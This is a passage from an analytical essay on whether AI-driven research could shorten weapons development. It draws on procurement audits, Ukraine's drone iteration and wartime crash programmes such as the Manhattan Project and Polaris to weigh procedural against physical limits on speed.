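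Alpha-2, another form of titanium aluminide, is a good test of how much this would help. In the 1980s, engineers preferred it for the National Aerospace Plane, a reusable hypersonic aircraft, because it was stronger and less brittle than the form GE later used. Long exposure to hot air then showed that it resisted oxidation no better than ordinary titanium alloys. Adding other elements made it heavier and more expensive without solving the problem. With a better theory of oxidation, engineers might have ruled it out on paper, and with an automated laboratory, they could have tested hundreds of compositions side by side. Either could have saved years of work on the wrong material, even if each oxidation test took as long as before.

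A military could also start using a material before it has finished testing it. A fighter might fly 300 hours a year, while an engine on a test stand that operates half the time would run for about 4,400. The test engine would age almost 15 times faster than the fleet, so mechanics could replace each part before it reached the age at which the test parts began to fail. The National Research Council notes that engineers already use some materials that don't last as long as they would like and replace the parts on a schedule, though this can be very expensive.

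With this approach, a new engine alloy might enter service after one or two years of tests instead of ten. The risk is that a fault first appears in flight, for example because pilots run the engine harder than the test crew did. A country at war might accept that risk more readily for an uncrewed aircraft than for one with a pilot.

Weapons with short lives avoid much of the problem. *Materials for Advanced Aerospace Platforms* notes that single-use and reusable boosters need different levels of durability, which affects the choice of material. If a hypersonic missile flies for half an hour, a half-hour test can cover its heat shield's whole working life, once engineers get time in a suitable wind tunnel. Its propellant, seals and glues may still have to survive years in storage. A military could reduce that requirement by setting a shelf life of two years and replacing the missiles more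 often, or by firing them soon after production.

Designers can also keep using materials that have already qualified. The National Research Council's *New Materials for Next-Generation Commercial Transports* (1996) mentions an aluminium alloy that went into the DC-3 airliner in 1936 and was still in use more than 50 years later. Small changes to a familiar alloy can also improve it. Fatigue cracks grew 60 percent more slowly in a related alloy that Boeing chose for its 777.

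New materials can come into use quickly when failure has minor consequences, as with consumer products. After people found that they could bend the iPhone 6 with their hands, Apple released a phone with a stiffer aluminium alloy the next year. *Faster* (2019) estimates that the alloy took about a year to develop. In the consequences of failure, a cheap attack drone is more like a phone than an airliner, because its owner expects to lose it.

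The table gives a rough judgement of which weapons could avoid long materials tests.

| Weapon | How long its materials must last | Could developers avoid long tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | Hours of flight, often soon after production | Yes |
| Missiles | Minutes or hours of flight, but often years in storage | Mostly, if the military accepts a short shelf life |
| Armour | Years on a vehicle, then an instant under fire | Partly: firing at it takes seconds, but heat, damp and vibration act slowly |
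| Engines for crewed aircraft | Thousands of hours | Only with constant monitoring and early replacement |
| Submarine hulls | Decades in seawater | Hardly, unless the navy keeps to familiar steel |

A submarine hull is the hardest case because a navy can't replace it on a schedule. The navy could put samples of a new steel under load in seawater on the day construction starts. If the boat took 11 years to build, the samples would have 11 years of exposure before the hull first went to sea, and would give early warning of most problems. If robots cut construction to two years, the samples would be only two years ahead of the hull.

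## How much of today's delay comes from procedure

A government can change its own rules, but it can't speed up physical processes such as the corrosion of steel in seawater. If most of the time needed to develop a weapon goes on approvals, budgets and caution, a determined country could remove that delay without any help from AI, and the minimum time physically required would be far shorter than today's schedules. The best evidence comes from the United States, where auditors review the largest programmes every year.

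### What holds up American programmes

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 programmes. The 12-year average applies to the major ones and will probably rise, because it leaves out six that have no current date for initial capability. Eight others have postponed tests or production decisions without changing their final date, so more delays are likely. A year earlier, GAO found that 24 of the 30 programmes that had not yet reached initial capability had already fallen behind their first full estimate.

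GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) attributes part of the delay to budgeting. Programmes have to secure long-term money before anyone knows exactly what the military needs, and officials then hurry to spend it to avoid losing it to another programme. The table sorts the main causes in the two reports into procedural and technical.

| Cause of delay | Kind | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
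| Rigid requirements, set years in advance | Procedural | New rules |
| Pressure to secure money early and spend it fast | Procedural | New budget rules, which need Congress |
| Staff cuts and hiring freezes | Procedural | Hiring, or AI that does the office work |
| A start with immature technology | Both | A rule against it, plus the work of developing the technology |
| Software faults | Technical | Better programming, then new tests |
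| Poor test results | Technical | Redesign, rebuilding and new tests |
| Poor workmanship and late parts | Technical | Better factories and suppliers |

Delay from immature technology is hard to classify as procedural or not, because a manager chooses to start too early, but the technology would take time to develop anyway. GAO wants the Pentagon to develop such technology separately and start a programme only when it is ready, and the Pentagon has agreed. Suppose a new engine needs five years of research and the missile around it needs another five. Starting the programme after the research would cut its official length from ten years to five, but the missile would arrive no sooner. Soldiers would get a missile sooner only if the developers first delivered a simpler one without the new engine, which GAO also recommends.

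The Pentagon has tried a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, with a target of five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies, some at readiness level 3 or 4, where engineers have only laboratory results. Seven of the eight current programmes that GAO reviewed still have technology that isn't ready. The F-15EX fighter did much better, reaching full-rate production within five years. It updates an aircraft that the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, and its critical technologies started at level 7 or higher.

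A faster route therefore seems to help most when the technology is ready, but even then it may not be enough. The Air Force used the same route to start fitting its B-52 bombers with engines based on a commercial model, and it now expects to reach initial capability 14 years after the start.

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined why 115 programmes had fallen behind, nearly all by at least six months. In 87 of them, tests showed that the weapon didn't perform as it should. Funding, scheduling or management problems affected 72, and trouble with manufacturing, software or integration affected 61. Problems with running the tests, such as a missing target or ship, affected only 26, and all 26 had at least one other cause of delay.

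At most 28 of the 115 programmes, about a quarter, were late for purely procedural reasons, because the other 87 had performance faults. But the study counts programmes rather than months of delay, so a two-month repair and a three-year budget gap carry equal weight. It also leaves out time for approvals that managers had included in the original schedule, so a programme could spend two years waiting for signatures and still finish on time.

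DOT&E oversees operational tests, so it had a reason to argue that testing isn't to blame, but auditors reached a similar view. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that oversight of these tests had led to few significant disputes and only limited delays.

None of these reports gives procedure's share of the 12 years. Suppose procedure takes four years, thinking takes four, and building and testing take the other four. Abolishing all procedure would cut the programme to eight years, making it 1.5 times faster. If AI then reduced the thinking to almost nothing, the programme would take about four years, three times faster than the original. To reach a factor of 10, the developers would still have to cut building and testing from four years to 1.2. Removing procedure alone would give a factor of 10 only if procedure took up nearly 11 of the 12 years.

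### Which barriers would fall in a war

Procedure alone can take that long. The US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025, according to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes eight barriers that slow the military's adoption of AI, with autonomous drones as the main example, and considers which would remain in an all-out war.

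| Barrier | Example | Steckler's expectation in an all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power for complex decisions | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent about a decade pairing an ageing drone with attack helicopters, though units often left it behind | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
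| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of one small attack drone | Much faster |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to disappear |
| Industrial challenges | Makers of uncrewed ships compete with AI data centres for the same engines | Higher output, but shortages of some parts would continue |
| Testing requirements | An uncrewed helicopter needed six years of tests and further development after its first flight | Faster, down to a minimum standard of safety |
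| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to use them | Still difficult |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Somewhat faster, with commanders still in charge |

Integration and oversight mostly slow a military down after it has its first units, so they matter less for initial capability. Bureaucracy, politics and testing cause delays before that. Steckler expects a war to remove much of the bureaucracy and politics, but doesn't want the Pentagon to treat testing as just another obstacle.

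It is hard to say how much of a test period is procedure. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012, for example, and it flew in 2013 but wasn't ready for operations until 2019. The Navy spent those six years on both development and safety checks. A series of accidents then grounded the fleet in 2020, so less testing would probably not have produced a better aircraft.

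Rushing development can also cause delays. Lockheed won the contract for THAAD, a missile defence system, in 1992 and began testing it in 1995. After years of failed tests, the company told Congress that it had rushed development and neglected quality control. The Army fielded the first system in 2008. More recently, the Pentagon bought Switchblade attack drones quickly and with limited testing, and they performed poorly against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

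### The reforms of November 2025

In November 2025, the Pentagon published its Acquisition Transformation Strategy, a plan to deliver weapons faster. The Pentagon has put new portfolio acquisition executives in charge of groups of related weapons, which should stop two offices from sharing responsibility for one drone. It has also abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its slow formal process for approving what a new weapon must do. The strategy lets officials adapt test plans to the size and type of programme. Officials are also considering a route that would use commercial products to deliver linked sensors and weapons within 24 months of a request.

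GAO collected most of its data by January 2026, too early to show whether the changes work. Steckler cautions that the old approval process, though slow, gave companies a clear statement of what the military needed, and that central control doesn't guarantee speed. A single office has run the F-35 fighter program since 2001, and the program has still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in extra costs.

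Staff cuts could cancel out some of the gains. Forty of the 48 programmes that GAO asked reported staffing problems. One lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. Another needs eight months to a year to hire someone from outside the government, get them a security clearance and teach them the job. Today's AI could probably take over some of the work these staff do, and automated researchers could do nearly all of it.

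The Pentagon has also cut the staff of its operational test office, DOT&E, by nearly 74 percent. If tests mostly reveal faults that already exist, a smaller test office might make schedules look shorter while leaving soldiers to discover the faults.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine shows how much faster approval can be when a country at war removes most of the procedure. Before 2022, its government took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. According to Steckler, it can now do so in as little as two weeks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* quotes an account of new products moving from prototype to the front line within weeks.

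The Strategist reports that a new battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted about seven months before it was replaced in 2022, five or six months in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. Replacement became about six times faster in three years, without superhuman AI. These figures don't measure how long engineers spent on each replacement, because many teams work at once. One team may need three months for a change that arrives a week after another team's.

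Russia has learned to work in a similar way. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, it tests improvised changes to its Geran attack drone in combat, makes the successful ones standard and drops the rest, all within weeks. So the speed doesn't depend on Ukraine's particular institutions.

How much of the delay comes from procedure depends partly on the weapon's price. Most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000, and the country uses about 9,000 drones a day. To be fairly confident about whether a change raises a drone's success rate from 20 to 30 percent, engineers need roughly 300 flights each with the old and new versions. Ukraine flies that many drones in under two hours, and 600 of them cost at most $600,000. The same comparison would take 100 years at PrSM's early rate of one flight every two months, and it would cost more than $1 billion at $1.8 million per missile,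 the average price in the Navy's Blackbeard order.

Commercial parts save more time, because engineers can buy motors, cameras and batteries that others have already developed and tested. In the first year of the war, nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components. The share had fallen to about 38 percent by 2025, as Ukrainian companies learned to make their own.

Feedback also arrives quickly. Ukrainian engineers work alongside combat units and receive live data on how their drones perform, according to Just Security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that interceptor drones improved through this kind of feedback until they could fly at more than 200 kilometres an hour, fast enough to catch Russia's Shahed attack drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ukraine Building Drone Industry Under Fire* describes how government officials help by identifying a need with the military, then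 giving developers with promising ideas grants and expert advice before a trial in combat.

Finally, Ukrainian soldiers accept that some new systems will fail. One told Steckler that when a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Officials are not always as tolerant of failure. A mobile workshop for repairing drones, invented in early 2023, took nine months to certify.

Frequent changes don't necessarily add up to rapid progress, because many of them only cancel out the enemy's last change. For example, when jamming cut the radio link between pilots and drones, both sides began to connect them with fibre-optic cable. The cable restored control that pilots had already had, and it limits where the drones can go. A hundred such changes might matter a great deal in the war but amount to much less than a century of progress in military technology.

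### Missiles and submarines

Some of Ukraine's methods work for larger weapons. The American company SpektreWorks won a contract for the LUCAS attack drone in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The contract was worth only $30 million, and the company may have had as few as 15 employees. But its engineers copied the Iranian Shahed, so they started from a design already used successfully in combat.

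A missile maker could copy the Ukrainian approach most easily for guidance software and for cheap, expendable missiles. It would be harder for a hypersonic missile, because hobby suppliers don't sell the heat shield it needs. A military can also accept fewer failures in missiles carried by crewed aircraft, because a missile that catches fire under the wing endangers the pilot.

A submarine meets almost none of the conditions. Each boat costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. In peacetime the navy gets no combat feedback, and a serious failure at sea could kill the whole crew. Faster approvals would help at the start of the programme and between its stages, but the shipyard would still have to build the boat. GAO reports that the first Columbia-class submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date, although the Navy has pushed back the official date for initial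 capability by only six months.

As with missiles, some equipment could still improve much faster than the rest of the weapon. A navy might update sonar software every few weeks, or send out small uncrewed vehicles and redesign those that fail, while the hull stayed the same for decades.

If a government removed all its procedure, a small drone might take only a few days of assembly and flying, but a submarine would still take most of a decade unless robots or new building methods shortened construction.

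### When slow purchasing becomes a danger

In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, Tom Davidson argues that procedure could become dangerous once technology speeds up. If progress is 30 times faster than in recent history, a military that takes three years to buy new technology fields equipment that is effectively 90 years out of date (3 × 30). A company, or a small group within a government, could skip the purchasing process and build modern weapons itself. Davidson suggests that either might defeat the conventional American military with about $10 billion, a hundredth of that military's annual spending.

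The argument holds even if research speeds up by less than a factor of 30. At ten times the old rate, a three-year delay leaves a military 30 years behind, about the lead that Aschenbrenner credits to the coalition in the Gulf War. At three times the old rate, the gap is only nine years, which might not decide a war.

A more doubtful premise is that a group outside the military has already built the new weapons and proved that they work. Scientific knowledge might advance 30 times faster while tested weapons advance only three times faster, and the gap between the group and the military depends on the tested weapons. The group would have to make prototypes, find somewhere to fire them and correct the faults, just as the military does. If each generation of a missile takes four years to build and test, skipping the paperwork wouldn't let the group fit a century of missile development into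 three years. Each design could still use newer science, but the group would have to trust weapons it had barely tested.

The $10 billion also looks small for weapons that need a lot of hardware. Judging from figures in GAO's report, the Air Force is spending about $2 billion on the prototype phase of its HACM hypersonic missile, which will produce 13 missiles. The group could afford five such projects at today's prices, with nothing left for a larger arsenal. Automated researchers and robots might make each project far cheaper, but Davidson assumes the hundred-to-one ratio rather than calculating it.

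The premise is much more plausible for software and small drones. An AI company could use its own computers to develop and test a new cyberattack before any government had heard of it. Drone makers can buy most of what they need from ordinary suppliers, and the LUCAS contract shows how few people a simple weapon may require. Even so, the group would lack the combat data that Ukrainian engineers get every day.

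A military also wouldn't have to keep its three-year delay. Ukraine cut its approval times after Russia invaded, and an American government that saw a rival's new weapons would probably do the same. A group working in secret might give no warning, so Davidson proposes making purchasing much faster before any threat appears, probably by automating it. Automation could remove most of the paperwork, but the military would still need time to test what it bought and train people to use it.

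Davidson's other proposals are to delay rapid technological progress until purchasing is fast and safe, and to watch for secret weapons projects. Inspectors would have the best chance of finding projects that need rocket launches or large factories. A cyber weapon or a warehouse of small drones would be much harder to detect, and these are also the weapons a secret group could develop fastest.

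## What the fastest and slowest weapons programmes of the past show

On 28 December 1942, President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants to make the material for an atomic bomb. Two years and seven months later, an American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima. The bomb programme, called the Manhattan Project, had the President's backing, almost unlimited money, and enough secrecy to ignore most peacetime politics. Crash programmes like this ran with very little of the procedure that slows weapons development today, so they help us estimate how fast people can think, build and test without it.

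### Three crash programmes

The table compares the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the US Navy's first ballistic missile for submarines, and with American radar research in the Second World War.

| Programme | Start | First success | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Approval of full-scale plants, December 1942 | First test in July 1945, first use in August 1945 | 130,000 at the peak | About $2.2 billion |
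| Polaris | New Navy office, November 1955 | First launch from a submerged submarine in July 1960, first armed patrol in November 1960 | 90 in the Navy office at first, plus contractors | About $2.2 billion in 1961 dollars, for three versions |
| Microwave radar | New laboratory at MIT, November 1940 | Tracked aircraft from a rooftop by January 1941 | Over 4,000 at the laboratory's peak | About $28 million up to April 1943 |

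The bomb's dates and cost come from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, and its peak workforce comes from the archived web page *Manhattan Project*. The dates for the start of Polaris and its first underwater launch come from NAVSEA, the command that builds the Navy's ships, and the date of its first patrol comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. The Polaris cost is less reliable, because it comes from Astronautix, an enthusiast's encyclopedia of spaceflight. The radar figures come from *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020), a study of the government office that ran American wartime research.

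Two of these programmes look faster than they were because much of the science came before the official start. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and Roosevelt first backed uranium research in October 1939, so the bomb took nearly six years from the first government decision. The radar laboratory could begin trials within two months because British scientists had just handed over the cavity magnetron, the component that made microwave radar practical. Its staff then spent about two years improving the basic technology before turning mainly to engineering and production in 1943.

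### What the Manhattan Project had to wait for

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to making the uranium and plutonium. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for about 84 percent of spending through 1945, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent.

Spending doesn't show how long each part took, but the dates also suggest that production limited the project's speed. Hanford's first plants for separating plutonium were finished in December 1944, seven months before the first test. Even with a perfect plutonium bomb design in 1942, the project would have had to wait for those plants. The design would therefore have saved at most seven months out of 31, making the project about 1.3 times faster.

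Faster thinking could also have sped up construction of the plants. Gosling reports that engineers at Oak Ridge couldn't draw blueprints fast enough to keep up with the builders. At Hanford, missing blueprints and a shortage of workers forced the contractor, DuPont, to stop work on the separation plants in the summer of 1943. Automated engineers could have finished the drawings sooner, though DuPont would still have needed workers or robots to build from them.

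The Manhattan Project's leaders saved time by doing work in parallel that would normally be done in sequence. In May 1942 they couldn't tell which of four methods of producing fissile material would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four. They dropped one in November and took the other three straight to full-scale plants, without building pilot plants first. DuPont received instructions to start design and construction one day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction.

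Skipping the pilot plants caused delays. At one Oak Ridge plant, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets, and the Army shut down the first production unit in December 1943. The first four units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late. Better engineers might well have foreseen dirty oil, so automated research could plausibly prevent this kind of delay.

Los Alamos worked on two bomb designs at once. It hoped the simpler one would work for both uranium and plutonium, and gave the harder one, implosion, low priority. In 1944, tests on the first reactor-made plutonium showed that it contained too much of an unwanted isotope for the simpler design. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium version of that design in July and had a working implosion bomb a year later.

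The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this problem, but nobody could measure it until a reactor had made some plutonium. More thinking about his warning could have led the project to prioritise implosion earlier, but it couldn't have replaced the measurement.

### Polaris and the gain from top priority

The Navy first planned to adapt the Army's Jupiter, a large liquid-fuelled missile, despite having doubts from the start about its size and safety. In March 1956 the Pentagon approved a solid-fuel programme alongside Jupiter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and the Navy later dropped Jupiter. Better analysis might have led the Navy to solid fuel at once and saved some of the first year.

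Developing the new missile probably set the pace after that. A former official told the U.S. Navy that in five years the country went from being unable to make a solid-fuel missile to launching one from a submerged submarine. Astronautix lists 87 development missiles, a total that probably covers all three versions. By comparison, the prototyping phase of the Navy's current hypersonic missile included only four complete missiles for flight tests.

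Instead of designing a new submarine, the Navy cut an attack submarine in half and inserted a section for the Polaris missiles. It designed Polaris A1 for early use and developed a more capable version, A2, in parallel. As Watson recounts in *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*, the Navy brought in an outside laboratory in 1957 to plan tests of the whole system, and Polaris got the highest national priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

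Sources differ on how much time this effort saved. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says the first patrol came five years early, which would mean the Navy finished a ten-year plan in five. A Time report from the period gives the original target as 1963, which would make the speed-up only about 1.5 times. Either way, making the programme a national priority saved a lot of time, but the speed-up was far below a factor of 10.

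### When a government suddenly buys far more research

Radar and the early work on fission were part of a much larger surge in research, in which the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to work on military problems. According to Gross and Sampat, annual spending by OSRD and its predecessor rose 23-fold in two years, from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million. The work eventually produced about 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents.

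Nobody knows how many of these inventions would have appeared anyway, or when, so these numbers can't be used to calculate a compression factor. Gross and Sampat stress that they have no counterfactual. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that the surge created clusters of technology companies whose effects lasted until at least the 1970s. This is evidence about where later innovation happened, but it doesn't show how much sooner any weapon arrived.

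One historian quoted by Gross and Sampat suggests a tenfold speed-up in malaria research, which he or she says made more progress in a single wartime year than in the previous ten. Malaria was a serious military problem because it could put whole divisions in hospital. But the earlier American research had been disorganised and short of money, so part of the speed-up came from its unusually poor starting point.

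Faster research also didn't produce a new drug in time for the war. The programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and about 80 in people, and found chloroquine, which became a very important treatment after the war. During the war, soldiers took atabrine, which was on sale before the programme began, so researchers only had to show that it was safe and work out the right dose. Automated researchers might have found chloroquine sooner by choosing better candidates, but they would still have needed trials in people.

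Penicillin shows that physical work isn't always the slow part. The government backed both growing the drug in mould and making it synthetically. Vannevar Bush, who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), expected the synthetic route to be cheaper and more practical, and some chemists promised results within months. They didn't succeed during the war, while American production from mould rose about 1,500-fold between June 1943 and June 1945.

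Better chemists might have solved the synthesis, or at least recognised how hard it was. The physical route won because manufacturers could scale up a process that already worked, but scaling up can't help a weapon that doesn't work yet.

The OSRD also chose problems that science was already close to making solvable. James Conant, one of its leaders, recalled that there was no time for much basic research, so "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Fission was a partial exception. Wartime schedules are therefore better evidence of how quickly known science can be turned into equipment than of how quickly the science can be discovered. A century of progress would require doing both, probably several times.

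### Weapons that stayed out of reach

Money and enthusiasm have often failed to produce a useful weapon. The US Navy's railgun used electricity instead of explosives to fire projectiles at hypersonic speed. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending 15 years and about $500 million on it, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a journal article on why the American military expects too much too soon from new weapons. Heat wore out the barrels quickly, and the gun needed so much power that it fired slowly and strained the ships' electrical supply.

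More thinking would have helped with some of this. If each shot takes 100 megajoules and the crew wants to fire ten times a minute, the ship must supply about 17 megawatts. A planner could compare that with what its generators can produce before anyone built a gun. Barrel wear is harder to predict. Automated researchers could have proposed better materials and shapes, but somebody would have had to fire the gun many times to see which lasted.

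The railgun was never a crash programme, though. By mid-1944 the Manhattan Project was spending $100 million a month, or more than $1 billion in 1996 prices. The Navy's whole 15-year railgun effort cost less than two weeks of spending at that rate. With far more money, the Navy could have tested many barrels at once and perhaps learned within two or three years whether the idea would work.

The Airborne Laser failed for a different reason. It was a powerful chemical laser on a modified Boeing 747, meant to destroy ballistic missiles just after launch. In the 1990s, Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall suggested it might be as revolutionary as the atomic bomb or the satellite. The Pentagon mothballed it in December 2011. Robert Gates, who had been defense secretary until that summer, explained that a working system would have needed a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy airspace.

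Anyone who knew the laser's likely range and the distance to the enemy's launch sites could have spotted this problem at the start. Better analysis would have saved the money or led the designers to a longer-range laser, but it wouldn't have made the existing design a useful weapon.

American missile defence had similar trouble in the 1960s. An Army official told Congress in 1961 that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus system. In 1966 the secretary of the Army said engineers had solved all the major problems with its successor. The first operational site opened in 1975, after more than 15 years of work, and closed within months because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack. Automated researchers could have built better interceptors, but the Soviet Union could have responded with more missiles and its own automated researchers.

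Scramjets, engines that burn fuel in a supersonic stream of air, have also taken decades. Engineers planned to use them in the National Aerospace Plane of the 1980s, and the Air Force is still testing HACM, a scramjet missile. A shortage of data at flight speed has probably been a large part of the problem, because ground facilities can reproduce only some of the conditions and flights have been rare. Better theory would make each flight more valuable, but more tests would probably have saved more time than more thinking alone.

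Of these four weapons, the Airborne Laser is the clearest case in which more thinking would have helped, mainly by ending the programme sooner. Abandoning bad ideas at the design stage saves money, and it can also speed up weapons development by freeing engineers and test ranges for better ideas.

### How many generations fit into ten years

Aschenbrenner imagines a sequence of three steps that take about two years each. The second step includes supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles. The Manhattan Project took 2.6 years to develop nuclear weapons alone, and Polaris took five years to develop a missile with a much shorter range than an intercontinental one.

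Different teams could develop the fighter and the bomb at the same time. A nuclear missile is harder to develop in parallel with the bomb, because its warhead has to be light enough for the missile to carry, and designers learned to make lighter warheads partly from earlier, heavier ones. If a programme like Polaris had to wait for one like the Manhattan Project to finish, the two would take 7.6 years. Fitting them into two years would require working almost four times as fast as those crash programmes did.

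If N generations of weapons have to follow one another within ten years, each has 10/N years. That is 3.3 years each for three generations, two years for five, and one year for ten.

Developers can ease this limit by starting a new generation before they finish the last, as the Navy did with Polaris A2. If each generation takes T years, and the next can start after a fraction f of that time, then:

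total time = T × (1 + (N − 1) × f)

When f is 1, each generation must wait for the previous one to finish, which gives the 10/N rule. The table shows how many complete generations fit into ten years.

| Time for one generation | One after another | Each starts halfway through the last |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years, like PrSM | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years, like Polaris | 2 | 3 |
| 2.6 years, like the Manhattan Project | 3 | 6 |
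| 1 year | 10 | 19 |

At today's average of 12 years for a major American programme, a century fits eight generations in sequence. Six overlapping generations at the Manhattan Project's speed would come fairly close to that, but twentieth-century programmes overlapped too. If each 12-year programme had started halfway through the one before, a century would have fitted 15 generations. Overlap therefore raises the compression factor only if developers use more of it than they did in the past.

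A fairer comparison is of the time one generation takes, with the overlap kept the same. A tenfold speedup would cut that time from 12 years to 1.2. People working at the Manhattan Project's pace would already be 4.6 times faster than today's average, so AI would have to make them about 2.2 times faster still. If they worked at the pace of Polaris, AI would have to make them about 4 times faster.

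Tenfold compression looks less extreme beside the fastest past programmes than beside today's schedules. The difficulty is doing it repeatedly. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people on one weapon, after scientists had discovered fission. A country in Aschenbrenner's scenario would need that pace for many weapons at once and for each new generation, including those that depended on undiscovered science.

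### Which steps someone who knew the answer could skip

Some delays in the twentieth century happened because people did not understand evidence they already had. Enrico Fermi produced fission in 1934 without recognising it, and the correct explanation came more than four years later. Some scientists noticed that the products behaved like lighter elements, and a researcher who took those hints seriously could have saved much of that time with a few chemical experiments. Somebody with perfect foresight could also have avoided other detours, such as the Navy's work on Jupiter and the failed synthesis of penicillin.

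Other links were physical. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so nobody could test one without first building a fission bomb. Jet engines needed alloys that could survive the heat, and an engine design alone wouldn't have provided them.

Stealth aircraft involved both kinds of link. Designers used computers to calculate how radar waves would scatter from different shapes, and somebody who already knew the right shape could have skipped that work. But the early shapes were so unstable that the aircraft needed onboard computers to stay under control. Knowing the right shape in 1930 wouldn't have been enough to fly a stealth aircraft, because no factory could have made those computers.

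The Soviet atomic bomb is the closest thing to a real experiment on this question. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing secrets to Moscow since 1942 and later worked at Los Alamos. After August 1945, Soviet leaders also knew that a bomb would work. Their first successful test was in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A richer country might have done it faster, because the war had badly damaged the Soviet economy. But the Soviet Union still needed years to build a bomb, even with good information about the design.

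Automated researchers might avoid many more dead ends than people do, but no spy could tell them which ideas had failed in weapons that nobody had built yet. They would have to work that out themselves, sometimes by testing. The twentieth-century chain also doesn't show how long the next one would be. Some future weapons might need only existing factories and a clever idea, which would make N small. Others might need materials and tools that engineers would first have to invent.

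### Why the famous successes may mislead

People remember the Manhattan Project and Polaris because they worked. Germany also studied fission during the Second World War, but ended the war little closer to a bomb than when it started. Japan built research machines but couldn't keep the work going through wartime shortages, and Britain decided it couldn't afford a full programme of its own. The average time across all the attempts would be much longer than the American time.

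The United States also had unusual advantages. Gross and Sampat point out that its economy was working well, its scientists began organising before it entered the war, and they could draw on decades of basic research. They warn that the same approach might have failed without these conditions. A country with automated researchers might have a similar stock of ideas, since AI could search the published literature, but it might lack spare factories and construction workers.

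The record could also make people too pessimistic about how fast weapons can be developed, because no past programme had superhuman researchers. Even the best-funded teams drew plans by hand, calculated with primitive machines and argued for months about which route to take. The Army opened its office at Hanford in February 1943, and the first separation plants were ready 22 months later. The work could have taken much less time with finished blueprints on the first day and no shortage of workers, but no past programme shows how much less.
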